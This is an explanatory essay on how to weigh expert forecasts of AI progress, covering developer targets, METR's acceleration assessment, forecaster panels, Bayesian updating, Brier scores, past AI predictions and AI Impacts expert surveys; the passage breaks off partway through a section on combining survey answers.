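# Expert Opinion as Evidence About AI Progress, and How to Weigh Developers Against Outside Critics

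## What does it mean to use an expert's opinion about AI as evidence?

Several kinds of expert make forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). Some work for developers, the companies that build the most advanced or "frontier" systems. Others study AI at universities and research institutes, and still others have little training in AI but a measured record of accurate forecasts on other subjects. Governments and investors plan around these forecasts, since few officials or fund managers can judge the technology directly. Yet the experts disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, will ever arrive, and their estimates of when differ by decades. An expert's opinion can still be evidence, much as a witness's testimony is. Its strength depends on what the expert was in a position to know and on what he or she would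 have said if the facts had been different.

### The current spread of forecasts

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post by the company behind ChatGPT, sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. Such a system could set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI wrote that, by its own measurements, it already had an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 target is a plan, and OpenAI attached no probability to it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, offered something closer to a forecast in October 2026, when he put artificial general intelligence (AGI) two to three years away, having earlier said three to five, according to Hunt (2026).

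Some of the earliest predicted dates come from outside the AI companies. In November the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, announced that all its authors expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines that milestone roughly as the point where a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human team working without AI. The largest single reason for the forecast was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had examined the internal research of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and concluded that progress there was about twice as fast as before.

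The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers a panel survey of April and May 2026, gives a much later date. The institute first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The usual summary, "AGI by 2050", leaves out that assumption. Multiplying the medians together gives a rough unconditional chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The definition of AGI is also demanding. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The superforecasters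 on the panel, who were chosen for their forecasting records, gave 2047.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, rejects the premise behind the early dates. Language models, which power chatbots, learn chiefly by predicting text, and LeCun holds that training on text alone can never produce human-level intelligence. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026) reported his reasoning on 30 November in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (pieces of text about a word long) at three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, which comes to about 115 terabytes. By this estimate, the child has taken in as much raw data through the eyes as nearly all the public text on the internet contains, and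 most of what the child has learned about the physical world is missing from that text.

The calculation is right, but it counts raw bytes, and most of what we see in one second repeats what we saw in the second before. LeCun's conclusion also leaves open how far systems can get if they learn from images, or by trial and error, as well as from text, and he gives no date.

### Four kinds of claim

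These people are not all answering the same question. OpenAI could have its automated researcher in March 2028 and the panel could still be right about 2050, because a system that does AI research need not outperform good lawyers and accountants at their own work. People also disagree about how long the gap between those two events would last. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, lists half a dozen milestones that people mean by "timelines", and argues that a superhuman AI researcher would build better AI, so that systems able to automate all white-collar work would follow quickly. Anyone who doubts this argument can accept both the early date for automated research and the late one for AGI.

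It helps to sort experts' claims by whether they concern what AI systems do now, test scores over the next year, the date of AGI, or effects on the economy, because each kind requires different knowledge.

Developers have the best view of present abilities because they can check their own internal data. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI agent effort for each day of human work. It also reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Outsiders can learn such things if a company gives them access. METR's researchers estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the assessment quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Even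 facts like these need interpretation. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its usage figures, and when it later applied a measure similar to METR's to its own models, it found only a small increase in speed, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported.

Forecasting next year's scores mostly means extending a trend and guessing whether it will change. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time the task takes a skilled human. At an 80% success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos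 model to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so more than four-fifths of the rise the experts expected by the end of the year had already happened. The experts, with their knowledge of AI, and the superforecasters, with their skill at forecasting, gave nearly the same forecast, and both appear to have been too low.

No one has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, because by the panel's definition it has not happened yet. Knowing the technology helps less than one might expect. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a careers charity's review of expert forecasts, points out that a specialist in one type of algorithm can publish good papers without being good at judging broad trends across the field. The charity also doubts whether superforecasters' skill carries over to an event decades off and unlike anything before it, since they earned their reputations on political and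 economic questions that were settled within a few years.

Claims about the economy also depend on things that no AI laboratory can measure internally, such as how fast firms reorganize, what regulators permit and what customers will pay for. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how AI would rank beside earlier technologies by 2040. On average, they gave a 35% chance that it would be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, a 24% chance that it would be comparable to agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be something larger still, on a par with the rise of humans. Someone who trains models has no obvious advantage over an economic historian on that question. Mother Jones also noted that the effects of AI can be harder to find in data on real-world use than in simulated tests.

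So we shouldn't assume that an expert who is reliable on one kind of claim is reliable on another. Hassabis presumably knows what DeepMind's unreleased models can do, which is a strong reason to believe what he says about those models but a weaker reason to believe his predictions about 2029. LeCun's decades of work on machine learning are relevant to whether AI can learn enough from text alone, but they are little help in predicting wages in 2035.

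### How far a statement should move a reader

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that by the end of next year AI agents will do week-long research tasks without help. A researcher then says that they will. How much the reader should change the estimate depends on how likely the researcher would be to say this if it were true and how likely he would be to say it if it were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the statement is as evidence.

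Say the researcher would make the statement in 60% of the cases where such a claim is true and in 20% of the cases where it is false. The ratio is 3. Out of 100 claims like this one, 30 are true and 70 false. He endorses 18 of the true ones and 14 of the false ones, so of the 32 claims that he endorses, 18 are true, which is 56%. The same result comes from odds, which are the chance of a thing divided by the chance of its opposite:

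new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = (30/70) × 3 = 90/70

Odds of 90 to 70 correspond to a probability of 90/160, or 56% again. The reader has moved from thinking the claim unlikely to thinking it slightly more likely than not.

If the speaker is a company chief instead of the researcher, and he would predict rapid progress in 90% of cases whether or not it was coming, he endorses 27 of the 30 true claims and 63 of the 70 false ones. Of his 90 endorsements, 27 are true, which is 30%, the same as the share of true claims overall. The ratio is 1, so his statement carries no information about the claim. The speaker's eminence isn't part of the calculation, so a Nobel Prize matters only to the extent that winners are more likely to make a claim when it is true than when it is false.

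By this test, OpenAI's remark that it is making "strong progress" toward 2028 is weak evidence. A company with a public target would probably say this in a good year or a mediocre one, though a company in serious trouble might have dropped the target, so the likelihood ratio is perhaps a little above 1. OpenAI's disclosure about human interventions is stronger evidence, since a company that wanted only to impress would have had little reason to publish it. The same test applies to LeCun. He had already warned the industry against relying on language models, so another interview making that point would be expected whatever the latest results were. However, readers can check his arithmetic without trusting him.

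An expert's change of mind is usually stronger evidence than a repeated opinion. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's assessment, and he presumably would not have moved it if METR had found little. But a reader who has already taken METR's findings into account should not count Lifland's reaction as new evidence. A similar overlap arose in November, when Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, was due to brief the leaders of the European Union. Hinton had been telling people that AI might outsmart them within ten years. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reports that he now planned to pass on a figure of 18 months that he had heard from the safety researcher Paul Christiano. A leader who heard this figure from both men would have only one estimate, plus Hinton's judgment that Christiano is worth listening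 to.

### Scoring a forecaster

The 60% and 20% above are invented. Estimating such numbers for a real person requires a record of forecasts that could have turned out wrong. Forecasters say a forecast resolves when a stated fact settles it on a stated date. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on whether anyone will be able to grade such predictions, examines the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report*. The report's final prediction this year is "AGI 2027", with no definition. Benaich grades his own predictions, and he marked two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But without a definition of AGI, he and his critics could look at the same systems at the end of 2027 and grade that prediction differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's question is much tighter, but it also depends on opinion, because it resolves according to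 whether most panelists agree.

The Brier score measures how far off a forecast was once the outcome is known. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Suppose four people forecast the same ten events, and eight of the ten happen.

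| Forecast on each event | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.25 |
| 95% every time | 0.18 |
| 80% every time | 0.16 |
| 95% on the eight that happen, 5% on the two that do not | 0.0025 |

The person who said 80% every time is perfectly calibrated, because the events she gave 80% happened 80% of the time. The one who said 95% was overconfident and was penalized for it on the two misses. Calibration alone is a modest achievement, though. The forecaster in the last row is slightly underconfident but far more useful than anyone else in the table, because she could tell which events would not happen.

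Real forecasts are harder to judge. Less than three months before their November update, Lifland and colleagues published model-based forecasts, the most aggressive of which gave under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by that month. They now read METR's assessment as implying that factor. If they are right, the earlier forecast scores at least 0.92, close to the worst possible. One such miss doesn't prove a forecaster bad, since events with a 4% chance happen about once in 25 times. It is also uncertain whether the speedup occurred. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

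### Who the experts are

Developers here include the leaders and technical staff of companies that build frontier systems. Outside researchers study AI but don't work for these companies. Superforecasters have a measured record of accuracy, usually on geopolitical questions, but most know less about AI than the other two groups. 80,000 Hours concludes that each group has its own weakness. Company leaders see the next generation of systems first, but they are selected for optimism and have products to sell. Published researchers understand the technology but have no particular training in prediction.

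A critic is someone who publicly disputes developers' claims about the pace or reach of AI, and a critic can work anywhere. The people involved do not divide into builders and skeptical professors, though news coverage often presents them that way. LeCun was already voicing doubts about language models while he was at Meta, which was building them. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he has since started his own company, AMI Labs, so the best-known critic of language models now has a business interest as well as a theory. Mint placed him among those who think AGI is far off, together with Fei-Fei Li, who runs World Labs, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain and former chief scientist at Baidu. It placed the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic in the camp that expects AGI within a couple of years, along with Hinton, who spent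 most of his career as a university professor and left Google in 2023.

Others have moved between groups or belong to two at once. Lifland was a leader of Samotsvety, a team of unusually successful superforecasters, before he helped write the AI Futures Project's scenarios. Christiano is a safety researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, and he gives his warnings in a personal capacity. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which takes no money from AI companies. Yet in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That is sooner than the date Hassabis gives for AGI. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

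## Are there grounds to expect experts to forecast AI well?

Few AI forecasters have a long, scored track record, but we can still ask whether experience makes people better at this kind of task. Psychologists have studied that question in other professions since the 1950s, and Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus that real expertise develops only under identifiable conditions.

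### Two conditions for trusting an expert's judgment

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough that signs visible now indicate what will happen later. The expert also needs a chance to learn those signs through practice and good feedback, ideally soon after each judgment. Kahneman and Klein mostly agreed, though they had expected not to. Kahneman had built his career on showing how often confident judgments are wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgments were often right.

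Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The infections produce early signs, and the nurses see many infants and soon find out whether they were right. Stock traders also get plenty of practice, but it teaches them little because share prices already reflect any public information that might predict them. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician whose predictions about which patients would get typhoid came true because he infected them by examining their tongues without washing his hands.

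Experts can't easily tell whether their own intuitions are reliable. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Confidence often reflects how well the evidence fits together, even when there is very little of it. Certainty about AGI is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is right, whether it comes from a company leader or a critic.

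A person can also be expert at one part of a job and poor at another. For instance, weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. So it makes sense to apply the two conditions separately to each kind of claim about AI.

Claims about what AI systems do now come closest to meeting both conditions. An engineer at a developer may read hundreds of a model's answers in a week, and when the model writes code, she can run it and see whether it works. Her judgment of how much the model speeds up her team's research is less trustworthy, because she never sees how the same project would have gone without it.

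Over the next year, scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which researchers test AI systems, are fairly regular, and forecasters can check their predictions within months, but they get little practice on any one benchmark. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review that language models largely drafted under the direction of researchers at RAND, makes this point. It notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them. A forecaster may see only a few generations of models tested on a benchmark before the field moves on to another.

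Forecasts of when AGI will arrive meet neither condition. Nobody has seen AGI arrive, so nobody knows which signs come before it, and forecasters will get feedback at most once. Forecasts of AI's economic effects partly meet the conditions. Electricity and other earlier technologies give some idea of how long firms take to change, but there are only a few such cases, the effects take decades to appear, and economists then disagree about what caused them.

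Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, the part of a judgment that an expert can't fully explain. When a forecaster writes out a calculation, as LeCun did when he compared text with eyesight, readers can check the steps even if they don't trust the forecaster's intuition.

### Tetlock's political experts

Long-range political forecasting lacks quick feedback too, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years testing how well experts do it. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends. They gave him more than 80,000 probability estimates. A typical question had three possible outcomes: no significant change, more of something, or less of it. Once the outcomes were known, Tetlock scored the estimates and compared them with simple rules such as "nothing will change" or "the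 recent rate of change will continue".

The experts did not clearly beat these crude extrapolations in any area, and formal statistical models did better still. Specialists forecast little better within their own fields than outside them. Kahneman and Klein summarize the result by saying that highly educated and experienced experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. They attribute this more to the environment than to the experts, arguing that large historical developments are too complex for anyone to foresee. They point out that the 20th century would have been very different if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

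Some of Tetlock's experts forecast better than others, and their style of thinking mattered more than their beliefs. He called those who explained events through one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many ideas and qualified their conclusions "foxes". The foxes were more accurate. The hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialties, where they presumably knew enough to explain away contrary evidence. Tetlock also found that the experts whom journalists consulted most tended to be less accurate, likely because confident people with simple stories are easier to quote than people who qualify their claims.

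These findings are a reason to discount the experts who appear most often in the news, whichever side they take in the dispute about AI. A developer who thinks more computing power will solve every remaining problem is reasoning like a hedgehog, and so is a critic who attributes every failure of a language model to the same basic flaw.

### Past predictions of human-level AI

The best-known study of old AI forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), also shows the risk of relying on a headline result. It used 257 predictions that other researchers had gathered from publications since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong read them and reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the prediction gave a range. The dates were often fifty years apart.

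Armstrong and Sotala then compared 62 predictions they classified as expert with 33 they classified as non-expert. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert ones. The two distributions looked nearly identical, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had added nothing.

That comparison rested on a misread spreadsheet, as Grace (2016) of AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The public dataset had no column showing who was an expert, but it had one recording how people had arrived at their predictions, and exactly 62 entries in that column read "expert authority". This label covered experts who gave no reasons and apparently also non-experts who relied on experts. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison.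 Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

Armstrong then produced a new breakdown that separates people working specifically on AGI from other AI researchers. It appears in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
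| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The AGI researchers may have known something the others didn't, or they may have gone into the field because they were already optimistic.

Two of the original findings still hold after the correction. The predictions disagree so widely that most of them must be wrong by decades, and a large share of them give a date about twenty years after they were made. The second pattern is worrying because it suggests that forecasters in different decades chose a date that felt comfortably far away and paid little attention to the evidence. Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed clustered in much the same way.

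However, the failed predictions can't show that forecasters are too optimistic in general, because until human-level AI arrives, a prediction can fail only by being too early. Someone who wrote in 1980 that it would take 200 years may be badly wrong, but their prediction would not be on the list of failures. Nor would a 2012 prediction that AI was 16 to 25 years away, since that means a date between 2028 and 2037, which hasn't come yet.

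A broader review, AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), found only weak evidence that forecasters habitually place AI about twenty years away, and little sign that bias caused the pattern. It concluded that AI predictions were less reliable than many other kinds but "still potentially fairly informative", since the forecasts as a group may contain useful information even when most individual dates are far off. Recent forecasts also no longer stay the same number of years away. Hassabis has shortened his estimate, and Sarma and colleagues found that estimates had shortened across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Forecasters who change their dates may be responding to evidence, which is better than repeating "twenty years", but they could also be following one another.

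Armstrong and Sotala made another distinction that the spreadsheet error doesn't affect. Some progress comes from what they call grind, meaning lots of work and money, and people can predict this fairly well. Even release dates for video games, which involve a good deal of creative work, are usually not wildly wrong. Other progress needs a new insight, which is harder to predict. Mathematicians, for example, seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher makes most sense if the remaining work is mostly grind. LeCun thinks building one needs a different approach. If he is right, developers can infer little about the date from past scaling, but he can't say when the new idea will come either.

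### A test from energy technology

Energy technology is a closer comparison than politics for the kind of progress that comes from sustained work. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks forecasts of energy costs made at various past dates against actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from structured surveys of experts, and the others came from simple statistical models fitted to the data available at those earlier dates.

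The models used two regularities. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. At 20%, three doublings take a cost of $100 to $80, then $64, then about $51. Under Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. When production grows at a steady rate, the two laws give the same curve. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) had earlier tested six such rules on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind.

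The models did better than the experts. Their ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a summary from the European Union's research service, lists the six as nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell. In five of the six cases, however, the middle forecasts from both methods were above the actual 2019 cost, so both underestimated progress.

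Surveys of wind specialists show the same error. Costs fell much faster than a 2015 panel had predicted, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021). As a result, experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half what the earlier panel had forecast. Experts also tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so actual results fall outside them too often, according to *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021).

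These findings apply only partly to AI. Meng and her co-authors studied a few related technologies over at most ten years. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that they warned against concluding that models generally beat experts. Climate policy also pushed energy costs down in ways that neither method anticipated. Still, METR's time horizon resembles a cost curve because both are series of measurements on one scale, and the expert panel's forecast for the end of 2026 appears to have been too low, as the energy forecasts were. For forecasts of such measurements, a reader has good reason to start from the trend and ask for specific evidence before accepting an expert's prediction that it will slow down or speed up. Cost curves don't help predict the date of AGI, because nobody knows what level on any scale would count as AGI.

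Experts can still contribute if forecasters ask them about things they can judge. Where a technology is too new to have a cost history, researchers have asked engineers how complex its components are and how much customization the components need. They then used data from older technologies to convert these ratings into a rate of cost decline. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that, in a check against three technologies, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. AI forecasters might similarly ask developers which tasks their models still fail at and why, then use past trends to estimate when models will succeed at them.

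### Probabilities of catastrophe

The chance that AI will wipe out humanity is especially hard to forecast. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments relying on such estimates, though not to the estimates as academic work. They argue that a state needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts people's freedom, and that a probability without justification is only a guess. They then consider each way a forecaster might justify one.

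Insurers justify their estimate of a driver's accident risk with the records of similar drivers, who form a group called a reference class. Forecasters have looked for a reference class for extinction by AI among animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

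A well-tested theory could make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilization, but astronomers can extrapolate from how often smaller asteroids hit the Earth, and physics helps them estimate how large such an impact would have to be. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated when AGI will arrive from the number of computations in a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates far shakier than those about asteroids, and the method doesn't address loss of control.

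The remaining option is to trust forecasters with good records. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Scoring better on other questions may not show that a group is more reliable on this one, because skill at predicting elections might not carry over to extinction, and errors about rare events barely affect ordinary scores.

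Narayanan and Kapoor show this with two imaginary forecasters. F always knows the true probability of an event. G knows it too but never says less than 1%, even if the truth is one in a million. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G misstates the probability of only one event in a hundred, by less than one percentage point. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that F had the better Brier score. G could therefore exaggerate every very small risk by a factor of thousands without anyone being able to tell from the scores.

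The figure of a trillion forecasts depends on F and G forecasting different events, so that luck on all the other questions hides the small difference between them. If they forecast the same events, that luck cancels out and about 80,000 forecasts are enough. That is still far more than anyone has on record for comparable questions, so the conclusion holds.

The essay's argument about scoring rules is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these rules push uncertain forecasters toward the high end of their range, because some rules heavily penalize a near-zero forecast if the event then happens. But suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. Her best estimate is the average, about 0.5%, so a forecast near the high end of her range doesn't mean the scoring rule has distorted it.

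### How far the argument extends

Narayanan and Kapoor exempt ordinary forecasts about AI from their argument. They consider forecasts of benchmark scores and economic effects "more achievable and meaningful", and they accept that a good record on such questions is evidence of future accuracy. Someone forecasting next year's time horizon, for example, can draw on past measurements and will be scored within months. But they think it is hard to decide what the results mean. They cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040, which forecasters collectively gave a 96% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought that passing those exams would be little evidence of whether AI could replace workers.

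The date of AGI is harder to classify. It has no good reference class, but people don't think of it as a one-in-a-million event, so the outcome will reveal something about the forecasters. Suppose Ann gives AGI an 80% chance by 2030 and Bob gives it 10%. If it arrives by then, Ann will have given the outcome eight times the probability Bob did, and if it doesn't, Bob will have given the outcome 4.5 times the probability Ann did. Now suppose Ann gives human extinction by 2030 a 1% chance and Bob gives it one in a million. If humanity survives, Bob will have given that outcome only 1.01 times the probability Ann did, and if it doesn't, nobody will be alive to compare their forecasts.

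The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people who ignore a forecast still make one implicitly when they decide what to do. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage. The measure is worth its cost if that chance is above 0.2%. A government that accepts these figures and turns the measure down is acting as though the chance were lower, even if no official has written down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on a forecast when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. As one reader commented under their essay, uncertainty applies in both directions, and someone who distrusts all such estimates can't be confident of that one either.

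Their partial answer is to favor policies that would do good even if the risk from AI were negligible, which a government can adopt without settling on a probability. They also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the size of the risk. For expensive measures that only make sense if the danger is real, someone still has to judge how likely the danger is.

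Sarma and colleagues suggest preparing for AI more like defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan. The planners pick plausible scenarios that would do great harm and work out a response to each, without waiting for everyone to agree on the odds. Their budget is limited, so they still need rough judgments of likelihood to decide which scenarios to prepare for first. Sarma and colleagues also point out that telling an official an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't help much unless the forecaster also says how a particular decision would change that chance.

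## What do surveys of AI experts measure, and who answers them?

Officials who want to know when AI might match human abilities often turn to surveys, because thousands of researchers' answers seem less arbitrary than one company leader's opinion. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has conducted four times. AI Impacts invites researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals.

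The best-known question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents have to assume that nothing seriously disrupts scientific work, so their dates don't account for possible disruptions such as a war or a ban on research. AI Impacts also asks when machines could take over every occupation, which it calls full automation of labor.

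| Survey taken in | Responses analyzed | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2116 (median answer) |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2024 dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The number of respondents comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2016 figure for occupations isn't strictly comparable with the later ones because it is the median of the raw answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), while AI Impacts calculated the others by averaging curves.

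By this measure, HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. The passage of time accounts for only eight of the 27 years' difference. The other 19 came from researchers revising their views or from different researchers replying. The 2024 figure, unlike the 2016 one, falls within the range of 16 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala found to be common in older predictions.

The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT's release between them may explain much of it, but AI Impacts also invited authors from six publication venues in 2023, up from two in 2022. The 2024 survey used the same six venues, and the forecast date still moved five years closer.

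### Every task by 2042, every occupation by 2098

The 2024 respondents put full automation of labor 56 years after HLMI, though it should come no later. An occupation is a set of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. If anything, full automation of labor should come first, because HLMI also covers tasks that are nobody's job.

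Sarma and colleagues read the occupation question as being about deployment as well as ability, which would explain a long delay, since firms might take decades to replace their staff and the law might reserve some jobs for humans. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, similarly suggests that people may expect humanity to bar AI from at least one job. But AI Impacts defines full automation by whether machines *could be built* to do each occupation, whatever employers or governments then decide. Respondents may have considered adoption anyway, in which case 2098 is a forecast of something outside that definition.

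Respondents may also have pictured different things. The phrase "every task" is abstract, while "every occupation" might bring to mind a particular nurse or judge and all the reasons she would be hard to replace. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and ways of asking may contribute. Differences between the people who answered each question can't explain the gap, because AI Impacts assigns questions to respondents at random.

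Most respondents probably don't have a settled belief about the date. Someone who had worked one out would give compatible answers to both questions. Many seem instead to form an estimate when they read the question, and the wording affects their answer. In 2016, the median respondent gave 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance when asked about occupations, which also look more like round guesses than calculations. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date for occupations moved by 48 years.

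Few of the AI experts surveyed specialize in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the subject, and only 10.3% chose the top answer, that it had been a particular interest of theirs, according to Grace's *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods.

The direction of change is better evidence than either date. AI Impacts uses almost identical wording each time, so any distortion from the wording should be roughly constant, and the dates for tasks and for occupations both moved earlier in each of the last two surveys. A reader can be fairly confident that published researchers expect advanced AI sooner than they did in 2022. But the same survey produced both 2042 and 2098, so it is selective to quote only one of them as evidence of whether researchers expect advanced AI soon.

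Some other answers depend less on wording. AI Impacts has three versions of a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and in 2023 the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. For the general version in 2024, the median was 10%, but some much higher answers raised the mean to 18.3%. Consistency across wordings doesn't make these estimates well founded, though. People also tend to choose round numbers like 5% and 10% when they think something is unlikely but possible.

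### How thousands of answers become one date

AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways. In the fixed-probability version, respondents say how many years until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. In the fixed-year version, they say how likely HLMI is within given numbers of years. Each respondent gets the same version throughout.

The two versions of the question should give the same result. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of HLMI within 20 years should answer "50%" when asked how likely it is in that time, and "20" when asked how many years it will take for the chance to reach 50%. In practice, people asked the fixed-year version tend to give later dates. AI Impacts therefore uses both versions and weights them equally, so its headline date depends partly on that weighting.

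To combine the answers, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three numbers to show how that person's probability rises over time. It then averages the curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines how to do this kind of analysis, using data from the surveys up to 2023. Fitting the curves and combining them both involve choices that can change the date a lot, as some invented numbers show.

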